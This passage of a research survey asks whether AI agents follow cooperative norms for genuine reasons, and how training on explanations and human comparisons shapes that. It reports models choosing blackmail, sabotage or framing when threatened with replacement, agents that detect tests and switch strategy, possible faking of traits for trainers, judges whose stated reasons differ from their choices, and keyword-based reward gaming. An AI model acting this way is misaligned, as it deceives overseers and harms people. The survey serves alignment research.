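*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that changed both the partners and the scenarios. Twenty-five teams submitted agents to Concordia, a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a program called the game master determines what happens. Every agent ran on the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around the model, such as the agent's memory and the questions it had to answer before acting, but did not train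 the model itself.

The contest used five environments, including ones in which players haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated a defence against raiders. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In some tests, most of the players were copies of the submitted agent. In others, the agent was alone among players with their own conventions, which it had to recognise and follow.

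The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Average scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that the organisers had labelled, before the contest, as likely to require persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a sign of overfitting, which is what surface compliance would look like in this setting.

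However, an agent willing to cooperate may have bargained badly and scored low, because the model was small and sometimes produced irrelevant text. A shrewd selfish agent would also score well, because the organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well for itself only by cooperating skilfully. The contest therefore measured whether cooperative skill carries over to new situations, but not why an agent cooperates. The new scenarios also used the same five environments, with different places, times and numbers of players, so they were a smaller change than going from a lake to a well.

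### When the moral choice costs money

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine language models in repeated two-player games where cooperating reduced the agent's earnings. Each game had one of three moral contexts or none. In the first context, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, competing firms could violate users' privacy, and in the third, they could sell a harmful cleaning product. The other player either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the set-ups a firm went bankrupt if its earnings fell too low. The researchers ran each of the 32 combinations five times.

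The moral contexts raised cooperation in all nine models, to levels ranging from 8% for Qwen-3-235B to 76% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20% without a moral context to 68% with one. All the models cooperated less when they risked bankruptcy.

The payoffs help narrow down an agent's reasons for cooperating. In one version of the game, a prisoner's dilemma, each firm chose whether to be honest or cheat. Two honest firms got 44 of the market's 88 customers each. A firm that cheated alone got 66 and left its rival 22, and if both cheated they got 30 each. Cheating a cooperative partner therefore moved 22 customers from one firm to the other but left the total at 88. In the other version, a public goods game, each player chose how much to pay into a shared pool. Backmann and colleagues define this game with a multiplier that makes the pool grow, but in their moral contexts the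 pool paid out exactly what the players had put in. So with a cooperative partner, cooperating did not increase the two firms' joint earnings in either game. Any reason an agent had to cooperate must have been something else, such as the contract, the users, the environment or fairness to the partner.

The detailed results, from the set-ups without bankruptcy, show how two models responded when the partner changed. The figures are cooperation percentages, averaged over five runs.

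| Situation | GPT-4o, partner cooperates | GPT-4o, partner defects | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partner cooperates | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy, two options** | 40 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| **Cleaning product, two options** | 62 | 80 | 95 | 37 |
| **Contract, two options** | 100 | 7 | 83 | 10 |
| **Contract, free choice of amount** | 100 | 100 | 98 | 90 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly stopped protecting users' privacy when its competitor did, although the users had done nothing to deserve it. This looks more like reciprocating the competitor's behavior than concern for the users. When its partner defected, GPT-4o still protected privacy 75% of the time but reported its earnings truthfully only 7% of the time. This seems more principled at first, since one could argue that users still need protection when a rival firm violates their privacy, whereas a partner who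 has broken a contract can't complain if the other side does too.

The last row of the table undermines that explanation. The contract was the same and the partner again reported nothing, but GPT-4o told the truth every time. In the researchers' examples, honesty also cost the agent more: 46.5 out of earnings of 93, compared with 8 out of 30 when there were two options. Whether a partner's breach excuses lying shouldn't depend on whether the agent picks an option or types in a number. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing every action and its outcome, as the two-option version does, may make defection seem legitimate.

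Some of these averages come from runs that differed widely. GPT-4o's 40% for privacy with a cooperative partner is consistent with two runs of complete cooperation and three of none, so the gap between 40% and 75% is weak evidence. GPT-4o's contract results varied much less between runs.

The researchers also reworded the instructions for two of the situations three times each. The cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. The new versions still mentioned the contract or the privacy violations, so they did not test the effect of giving the actions neutral names. The study also did not remove a sanction, since the partner always found out what the agent had done. Backmann and colleagues decline to treat any of this behaviour as evidence of genuine moral reasoning.

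### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a boat passes 300 test cases drawn at random from some range of situations. If its true failure rate in that range is $p$, the chance of passing them all is

$$(1-p)^{300},$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%. Testers can then be fairly confident that the boat fails in fewer than one in a hundred such situations. They have learnt nothing about situations outside that range. If all the tests take place in summer, the rule "spare the spawning fish unless the lake is frozen" passes every one.

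However many cases the testers try, some narrower rule will fit them all. Oldenburg and Tan built an artificial agent that infers norms by watching others. It observed three experienced agents in a simulated orchard beside a river and judged which of 68 possible norms they were following. When the experienced agents followed five norms, the observer correctly identified 83% of them on average by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had adopted were among those five. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted, because the others cleaned the river regularly and it had never seen them move in such conditions. People who infer an agent's rule from its test results can also mistake a pattern in the cases they observed for the rule the agent follows.

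Tests can also mislead if an agent recognises them. Two entries in the Concordia contest had features of this kind, built in by their human designers. One, Sherlock, looked for likely allies among the other players to work out which type of test it was in, and switched strategies accordingly. The other tried to detect copies of itself so it could cooperate with them. Neither finished near the top, but they show that an agent's behaviour in a test can depend on features of the test. If an agent can tell the test lake from the real one, even a flawless record on the test lake is little evidence of what it will do on the real one.

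Asking the agent why it cooperated does not overcome these limits, because its stated reasons may not match its judgements. Contest participants often found that an agent's dialogue did not match what it did next.

### Does the reason matter?

One view is that having a reason just means behaving the right way in all relevant cases, including cases that never happen. If two boats would act identically in every possible situation, no one on the lake could have grounds for preferring one to the other. This view applies equally to people and machines, and it avoids arguments about what a program really believes. But no tester can try every case, and an agent's internal workings may indicate what it would do in the untested ones, so even someone who holds this view has a practical reason to examine them.

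Others think that the internal process matters in its own right. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) call an action externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it, and internally justified if the reasons the agent has favour it. Suppose a boat avoids the spawning bay because its map wrongly shows rocks there. Staying out is externally justified because it saves the fish, but the boat does not have that reason, so it will sail in once someone corrects the map.

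Baum and colleagues propose an agent whose reasons people can read directly. In their example, a robot delivering a package across a narrow bridge may find someone drowning, or meet someone on the bridge whom it would push into the water by going ahead. The robot stores rules that link a fact to a duty, such as "someone is drowning, so rescue them" and "someone is on the bridge, so wait". At each step, it finds the rules that apply and uses a ranking to settle conflicts between them. It then blocks every action that does not fit the remaining duties, and ordinary reinforcement learning chooses among the other actions.

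The robot learns its rules from corrections. If it waits at the bridge while someone drowns, a judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because a person was drowning. The program adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the one the robot had followed. Each correction thus includes the reason, which a pairwise comparison leaves out. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version with an automated judge, and it learnt such rules and acted on them in initial tests in a simulated bridge world.

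On the lake, this design would let people check whether a boat had stored "fish are spawning here, so stay out" or "this is the north bay, so stay out", even before the fish moved. But the designers have to supply labels such as "fish are spawning here" and specify which actions would fulfil each duty. The rule also doesn't include why spawning fish matter, so if the bay became overcrowded, the boat would stay out until a judge taught it an exception. A neural network trained on comparisons has no list of rules to read, so researchers would first have to work out what its internal states represent and whether changing them changes what it does.

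A third position is that stable compliance is enough. People often follow norms by habit, and nobody accuses them of faking. Habits also take little effort and are predictable, whereas an agent that reconsiders a norm every time may find reasons to abandon it. Oldenburg and Tan agree that some norms are best learnt as habits, and that reasoning about a norm's function is too demanding to do all the time. They suggest that agents follow learnt rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms when it is worth the effort. Such an agent must be able to tell when a situation is new in a way that matters, and it cannot learn this from habit alone.

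The reason therefore matters more when circumstances are likely to change and when mistakes would take longer to notice. Habit may be good enough on a lake where the fish always spawn in the same bay and a warden checks the boats every day. It is much riskier for agents sent to many different lakes, with no warden to tell them the fish have moved.

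## Does training on explanations teach more than training on choices?

A comparison omits the judge's reason, so an obvious remedy is to supply it during training. This is easy to try with language models because they already learn from text. In the clearest experiments, researchers vary the explanation while keeping the choices the same, then test the model in situations the training did not cover.

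### One set of cheeses, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations that fit the spec. Model spec midtraining adds a stage before this fine-tuning. After learning to predict ordinary text, the model trains on varied synthetic documents that discuss the spec. The documents teach the model how it should behave and why, and the conversations then teach it to behave that way.

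In the experiment, the conversations expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. A liking for affordable things would explain these preferences, but so would a liking for American things or a taste for certain cheeses. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each of the first two explanations. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about affordability and another on documents about American values, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

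The cheese preferences alone were consistent with more than one value, and the documents determined which one the model learned. Documents might also determine which of several reasons a model learns from examples of cooperation. However, cooperating often requires a model to give something up, while preferring a cheaper painting does not. The fine-tuning also used imitation, without comparisons or a reward model.

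### When behaving well has a cost

A second experiment by Li and colleagues used a more realistic temptation to cause harm. A model working as a company's email assistant discovers from the messages that it may be replaced, and it could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. Harmful actions of this kind are called agentic misalignment. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning conversations were single exchanges with a user, so they did not resemble the test.

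The researchers compared their method with a baseline that used only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024. In that stage, a model imitates responses that include written-out reasoning. The figures below are the percentages of tests in which the model behaved harmfully.

| Model | Original rate | Deliberative-alignment baseline | Spec documents and conversations |
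|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-32B** | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 54 | 14 | 7 |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results. On both models, training on documents and then on conversations without written-out reasoning also did better than the baseline. Training on documents about the reasons for the spec therefore helped more than training on responses that reasoned about it.

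That advantage may not last with more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer if the conversations had no written-out reasoning, but only 10 times fewer if they did. With the largest datasets, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misalignment by imitating reasoning alone, so the test could no longer distinguish the two methods. Explanations may only reduce the number of conversations needed to reach the same behaviour, and it would take a harder test to show whether they do more.

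When a model reads the explanations may also matter. In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader warned that a model aware of its own situation might conclude that its trainers want to see certain traits and pretend to have them. A reply, apparently from one of the researchers, said that the method normally starts with a model that has had no chat training and so lacks this awareness. The misalignment tests, however, used models that had already had chat training, so the low rates of harmful behaviour in those tests don't show whether the models were pretending. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses a similar training stage to teach compassion, also notes that the material a model learns last may influence it more.

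### Explained rules and longer rules

A spec with explanations is longer than a list of rules, so it might work better just because it contains more detail. Li and colleagues tested this by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

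Both longer specs reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. With bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time. More detailed rules lowered the rate to 12%, and explanations lowered it to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

On the lake, the bare rule might be "stay out of the north bay". An explained rule would add that fish spawn there and that next year's catch depends on them. A more detailed rule might say to stay out from April to June, even when chasing a drifting net, but to go in if someone is drowning. If the fish start spawning in another bay, the explanation still implies that boats should avoid it, while the detailed rule helps only if whoever wrote it foresaw the move. But several specific rules can also hint at their shared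 purpose. If boats must stay out in the spawning months but may enter in winter, that is some evidence that the rule concerns the fish. This may be part of why detailed rules carried over to unfamiliar situations in the experiment.

### The right choice, with and without reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) kept the choice the same and varied the reasoning around it. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

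The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and used a language model to filter the responses, keeping only those that refused the harmful option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every example made the right choice in a situation very like the test. They then generated responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to oppose deception, again kept only the refusals, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice, while the earlier ones might just ignore the harmful option. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3%.

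This is stronger evidence for teaching reasons than a comparison in which the choices also differ. But the instructions could have changed more than the reasoning, for example by making the responses more open or more deferential to people. The experiment shows that the text around a correct choice matters a great deal, but not which part of that text is responsible for the effect.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the examples with the preference model they used for RLHF, but this worked less well than using the judge. They think the preference model was a poor guide to how an assistant should act in such situations. Most of Claude's earlier safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, where it had no tools and so could not act on its own. A reward model for cooperation could have the same weakness if it was trained only on comparisons of conversations about sharing, and never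 on cases where an agent could gain by taking more.

In the most efficient dataset, the assistant faced no dilemma itself but gave thoughtful advice to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced the misalignment rate to about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

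The quality of the advice mattered. Claude rewrote each response after rereading the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the original 22%.

By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas resembling the tests and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from those dilemmas, as we would expect from surface compliance. The "reasoning" in these experiments was the explanation shown to the user, because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. They mostly used imitation but report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. All the models were Anthropic's own.

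### Knowing a principle before acting on it

A model can learn to recite a principle without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this after training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. The largest drop in the blackmail rate was from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled more of the constitution tended to blackmail less, so they had not merely memorised it. Even so, they answered differently depending on whether a question was about what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

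An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a wider gap when it adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Its early models could list the traits in the training documents but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and its models often lost other abilities. Midtraining eventually improved scores on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on conversations improved scores on all of them.

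Some of the difficulty came from examples that were each sensible but misleading as a set. To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, the team generated conversations in which it did so. The model learnt to ask all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Similarly, a boat trained only on cases where fish are spawning could learn to stay out of the bay all year. The team suspects that an explanation works better if it also covers when to set a trait aside and how to weigh it against others.

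The team also tried replacing imitation with comparisons. It paired each response that showed a trait with one generated without instructions about the trait, then trained on the pairs with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO had mostly made the rejected responses less likely, without making the preferred ones more likely. The variant sometimes did slightly better than imitation, but the training was harder to keep stable.

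### Adding reasons to comparisons

Reasons can also become part of the preference data. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) attached a written reason to each pair of responses and trained the model to predict that reason as well as the choice. Their loss adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(q \mid x, y_w \succ y_l).$$

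Here $q$ is the written reason for preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\gamma$ now sets how much the reason counts. Suppose people prefer a plan in which neither boat fishes in the bay, and their written reason is that fish are spawning there. Two models each give this choice a probability of 0.88, so both have a DPO loss of 0.13 and are equally good by that measure. If $\gamma = 1$ and one model gives the written reason a probability of 0.9, its total loss is 0.23. If the other gives it a probability of 0.1, its total loss is 2.43, so training will change that model much more.

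However, the loss just adds the two terms, which influence each other only because they train the same network. A model could therefore predict the right reason and still base its choice on something else, such as the colour of the water.

In tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, DPO with written reasons needed about 3,000 examples to beat the supervised model in 60% of comparisons, while ordinary DPO needed about 9,000. The model also appears to have learned something from the reasons that it did not learn from the choices alone. In one dataset, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet ordinary DPO produced answers more than five times as long as those from DPO with reasons. Just and colleagues observed that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness.

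The content of the reasons mattered too. A model trained on reasons shuffled so that none matched its example won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. Wrong reasons can do harm, so this gap doesn't measure how much the right ones helped. Language models wrote all the reasons and GPT-4o judged the results, so neither step involved the people whose preferences the method should capture.

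A recent robotics study tried reasons from people. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons between routes taken by a simulated off-road robot. Besides choosing a route, people selected reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The reward model had one output for the score and another for the probability of each reason, both drawing on the same internal representation. Its loss was

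$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reason}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}},$$

where the first term is the usual loss for the choices and the second penalises wrong predictions of the reasons. The third term, called regularisation, has nothing to do with reasons. It discourages rewards that are very large or that change sharply from one moment to the next.

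The robot then trained on a mixture of the ordinary task reward and the learned human reward. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it reached its goal without a collision, for two weights on the human reward.

| Reward model trained on | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices only** | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| **Choices and reasons** | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| **Choices and regularisation** | 75.0 | 81.7 |
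| **All three** | 78.3 | 73.3 |

Adding reasons improved on choices alone, but regularisation alone did better than reasons alone at both weights. Three people who compared routes without knowing which method had produced them gave a similar verdict. At the lower weight, the preference rate rose from 33% to 65% with reasons and to 68% with regularisation. Some of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from a better-behaved reward function rather than from learning what people care about. The study also used a single robot avoiding fixed obstacles, so it had no other agent to cooperate with. Nayak and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work.

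### Judges that explain before choosing

A reward model can also be a generative judge, a language model that writes out its reasons and then names the better response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected about 7,000 pairs of responses, with annotators' choices and written justifications, and used them to train a judge with 70 billion parameters.

The judge trained on explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of how often a judge picks the better of two responses. An otherwise similar judge that learnt only to name the winner scored 90.0. Explanations did help in the category closest to the training data, telling excellent general answers from good ones, where they raised the score from 80.0 to 82.2. Reward models that score each response separately did better overall, with the best reaching 94.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can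 learn why one response is better more effectively by working it out itself than from people's explanations. They also caution that their dataset was small and that annotators wrote the justifications freely, so more structured explanations might give a different result.

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge model without human-written explanations. The judge wrote several assessments of each pair of answers, and DPO trained it to favour those that ended in the choice people had made. To test whether this made the judge harder to mislead, they planted a false clue in a set of mathematics questions by making the correct answers wordier, then reversed the clue at test time. When the clue affected more than about a third of the training data, a judge that wrote reasons was misled much less than one that only chose. For a similar clue about formatting,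 the threshold was about a fifth. On ordinary test questions, writing reasons made little difference.

A reward model for the lake that had to write out its reasons might likewise be less likely to reward slow sailing. But its stated reasons might not be what determined its choice. As Ye and colleagues increased the training data from 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of assessments, the judge's choices became more accurate and its reasons were more often correct, but the reasons agreed less with the choices. In one example, soldiers have five days to lay 2,000 metres of line, and they lay 350 metres a day for the first three. The judge correctly preferred the answer that they must lay 475 metres a day for the last two days to the answer of 700. But in its explanation, it called the wrong answer accurate and mentioned only a difference in presentation.

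The researchers suspect this happens because only people's choices determine which assessments count as good. Training therefore improves the judge's choices more than their link to its explanations. GPT-4o scored the explanations, so the exact degree of agreement is uncertain, but the soldiers example is easy to check by hand. People who read such a judge's explanations could think fairness determined its choices when something else did.

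### Rewarding moral reasoning

Reinforcement learning can reward the reasoning as well as the action. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) did this for three ethical theories, utilitarianism (achieving the best outcome), deontology (fulfilling duties), and virtue ethics (being a good person). Each dilemma had two possible actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which one each theory supported. One dilemma is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who cannot fight now but soon will. The label is to kill him under utilitarianism and to refuse under the other two theories.

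An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, for each theory. They trained each copy on 119 dilemmas over which the theories disagreed and tested it on 50 new ones. A copy earned 3 points for choosing an action that fitted its theory, lost 1 for choosing one that didn't, and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points.

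The researchers converted the model's agreement with the three theories into scores that add up to 1. The utilitarian copy's score for its theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological copy's rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics only lowered that theory's score, which started at 0.586. An and Du attribute this to the model's existing leaning towards virtue ethics, but a score of 0.586 could still have risen a lot. The two improved scores are the highest each copy reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training, so they are probably somewhat too high. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

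The reward may not have taught reasoning. A wrong action earns at most 1 point and a right one at least 3, so the word bonus can't make a wrong action score higher than a right one. But a right action earns the full 5 points even if the model's argument doesn't support it, as long as the argument includes enough words about duty. An agent could likewise learn to talk about fairness while choosing by some other rule. Every copy received both kinds of reward, so the results don't show whether rewarding the words added anything to rewarding the actions.

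### From explained choices to cooperation

In these experiments, a model's restraint never depended on what another agent did. The email assistant should refuse to blackmail anyone whether or not other assistants refuse. A cooperative norm is harder to explain because one reason to follow it is often that others do too. A document explaining why a boat should spare the bay must also explain what the boat should do when another boat raids the bay.

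Cooperation also has to persist through training that may reward uncooperative behavior. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in tasks that encourage it. A social dilemma creates a similar incentive, because a boat trained on the value of its own catch gets more reward by raiding.

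The cheese experiment could be adapted to test this. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that boats stay out of the bay to protect the stock, and another on documents saying that they stay out because they promised the villagers. Both copies would then train on the same comparisons, in which judges always prefer the boats to stay out. If the bay later became overcrowded with fish, as in the first of the five variations described earlier, the first copy should fish there in moderation and the second should still stay out. The researchers could then train both copies on their own catches and see how long the difference lasted. A third copy, trained on detailed rules as long as the explanations, would show whether the reasons themselves had made the difference.

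With several agents, it would also matter who knows about the explanations. If every boat has learnt the same reasons and knows that the others have too, each can reasonably expect the others to spare the bay. On Bicchieri's account, such expectations sustain a norm. But a selfish boat with the same knowledge would realise that the others are unlikely to raid the bay and that it could have the bay to itself.

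## How are human comparisons turned into rewards for a team of agents?

The experiments with explanations trained one model at a time. When several agents act together, a judge usually watches all of them in one clip and gives the clip a single label. The training method must then turn that label into a separate signal for each agent. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in team tasks, where every agent receives the same reward.

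### How an idle boat gets credit

Suppose the two boats on the lake now have a single owner, who cares only about the total number of crates of fish they land. Boat 1 lands four crates on a good day and one on a bad day, and good and bad days are equally likely. Boat 2 can help, which adds one crate, or drift, which adds nothing.

| | Boat 1 has a good day | Boat 1 has a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat 2 helps** | 5 crates | 2 crates |
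| **Boat 2 drifts** | 4 crates | 1 crate |

The owner compares a random clip in which boat 2 helps with a random clip in which it drifts, and always prefers the larger catch. In one case out of four, boat 1 has a bad day in the helping clip and a good day in the drifting clip. The owner then prefers the drifting clip, with four crates, to the helping clip, with two, and boat 2 gets credit for drifting although the owner has made no mistake.

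This error averages out over many clips, because helping adds a crate whatever boat 1 does. A larger team needs more clips, since each extra boat adds variation unrelated to boat 2. The error doesn't average out if the boats respond to each other. For example, if boat 1 works hardest when boat 2 drifts, the clips where boat 2 drifts may show the larger catches, no matter how many clips the owner watches.

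A better signal for boat 2 would compare the team's reward with what the team would have received if boat 2 had drifted:

$$D_2 = r(s, a_1, a_2) - r(s, a_1, \text{drift}).$$

On a good day, helping earns $5 - 4 = 1$ and drifting earns $4 - 4 = 0$. Helping and drifting also earn 1 and 0 on a bad day, so boat 1's luck no longer matters. But this subtraction requires a reward model that is accurate about events that never happened. Training can therefore go wrong if the reward model misidentifies which events earned the owner's approval, or if the learning algorithm misidentifies which boat caused them.

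### One reward model for the whole team

The most direct method extends the single-agent procedure. A judge compares two joint trajectories, and a reward model learns from the judge's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, taking every agent's actions as input. A multi-agent learning algorithm then trains the team, using the model's scores as rewards.

Judging a whole team with one verdict is difficult because the judge must combine the agents' different contributions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team video game with attackers, defenders and supporters.

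The reward model must also infer which steps in the clip mattered. The loss depends only on the total reward for each clip, so a reward of 10 at the last of ten steps fits as well as a reward of 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues found that their reward models tended to concentrate the reward in a few steps, which gave the agents little guidance the rest of the time. They also warn that expert teams often begin with a fixed routine, such as a particular signal, and that a reward model can learn to recognise experts by that routine without learning what makes them effective. A team trained on such a model might learn the routine without learning to work together.

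Their remedy adds a penalty for sudden changes between neighbouring steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \left\| r(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h) - r(s_{h+1}, \mathbf{a}_{h+1}) \right\|^2\right].$$

In the example, the sum is 100 for the single spike and 0 for the ten equal rewards. Dividing by the variance of the rewards keeps the penalty in proportion to their size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

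Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on four simulated tasks. It improved the average return from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread, where each agent must cover a different landmark, and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference, where each agent knows only its partner's destination and has to communicate it. It did not help in Tag, where three agents chase a target, or in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. In those two tasks the true reward comes only at isolated moments, when the agents catch the target or serve a dish, so assuming a smooth reward may be wrong. Cooperation on the lake can also depend on one moment, such as the decision to turn away from the spawning bay.

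Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, offer a more flexible way to divide up the score. A transformer can read a whole clip and learn how much weight to give each agent at each step. In simplified form, the clip's score is

$$R = \sum_t \sum_i w_{t,i}\, r_{t,i},$$

where $r_{t,i}$ is the score for agent $i$ at step $t$ and $w_{t,i}$ is its weight. If boat 2 throws boat 1 a rope at a critical moment, the model can give that step a large weight and ignore the hours of sailing before it. The weights come from the same labels as before, though, so they show what helped to predict the judge's choices, which need not be what the judge cared about. One such method, MAPT, was among the rivals that Mu and colleagues used in their experiments, described below.

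### Splitting the team's value between agents

Even with a perfect team reward, each boat still has to find out what its own actions contribute. Many algorithms do this through a value function $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, which estimates the total future reward after the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. Value decomposition networks (VDN) write the team's value as a sum of one term for each agent:

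$$Q_{\mathrm{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, a_i).$$

A related algorithm, QMIX, allows any combination that increases with each $q_i$. With either algorithm, if every boat picks the action with its own highest $q_i$, the team gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{\mathrm{tot}}$. The trainer can therefore use information about all the boats, and each boat can later act without knowing what the others have chosen.

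A sum of one term per boat cannot represent every kind of teamwork. Suppose two boats can each hold one end of a large net or drift. If both hold it, the team gains 4. If only one does, the net tangles and the team loses 1, and if neither does, nothing happens. In any such sum, the values of "both hold" and "neither holds" must add up to the same total as the values of the two cases where only one boat holds the net, but here the totals are 4 and −2. What the boats learn then depends on the recorded behaviour. If boat 1 drifts 90% of the time in the data, boat 2 gets an average of $0.1 \times 4 - 0.9 = -0.5$ for holding the net and −0.1 for drifting, so it learns to drift, although the team does best when both hold the net.

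Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, combine this kind of decomposition with learning from comparisons. Like DPO, their method has no separate reward model. It relies on the fact that a value function already implies a reward:

$$r(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{\mathrm{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_{\mathrm{tot}}(s')\right].$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{tot}}(s')$ is the value of the next state, averaged over the actions in the data with more weight on the better ones. If an action has a value of 10, the next state is worth 8 on average, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the action's own reward must be $10 - 0.9 \times 8 = 2.8$. Bui and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the judges' choices train the value function directly.

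A mixing network then builds the team's values from those of the agents:

$$Q_{\mathrm{tot}} = \sum_i w_i q_i + b, \qquad V_{\mathrm{tot}} = \sum_i w_i v_i + b'.$$

The mixing is linear so that the training objective stays concave in the agents' values (equivalently, the loss stays convex), with no false peaks where training could get stuck. The logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is a concave function of the difference in reward, and mixing by a weighted sum preserves that concavity. Bui and colleagues prove that a mixing network with a second layer destroys this property, and note that earlier work found such networks prone to overfitting on small datasets. Training can still get stuck in practice, because the guarantee treats the agents' values and the mixing weights separately, while neural networks compute both.

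The last step gives each agent a policy of its own. Each agent imitates the recorded actions, but copies an action more strongly if the team's joint action was better than usual. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(Q_{\mathrm{tot}} - V_{\mathrm{tot}})/\beta}\, \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s_i)\right].$$

If $\beta = 1$, a joint action worth 1 more than $V_{\mathrm{tot}}$ gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 less gets 0.37. When agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The team's objective therefore splits into one part per agent, and the policies that are best for the separate parts are also best for the team. Without this property, each boat could do well by its own measure while the team did badly. Bui and colleagues prove that the property holds for any mixing network, not only linear ones.

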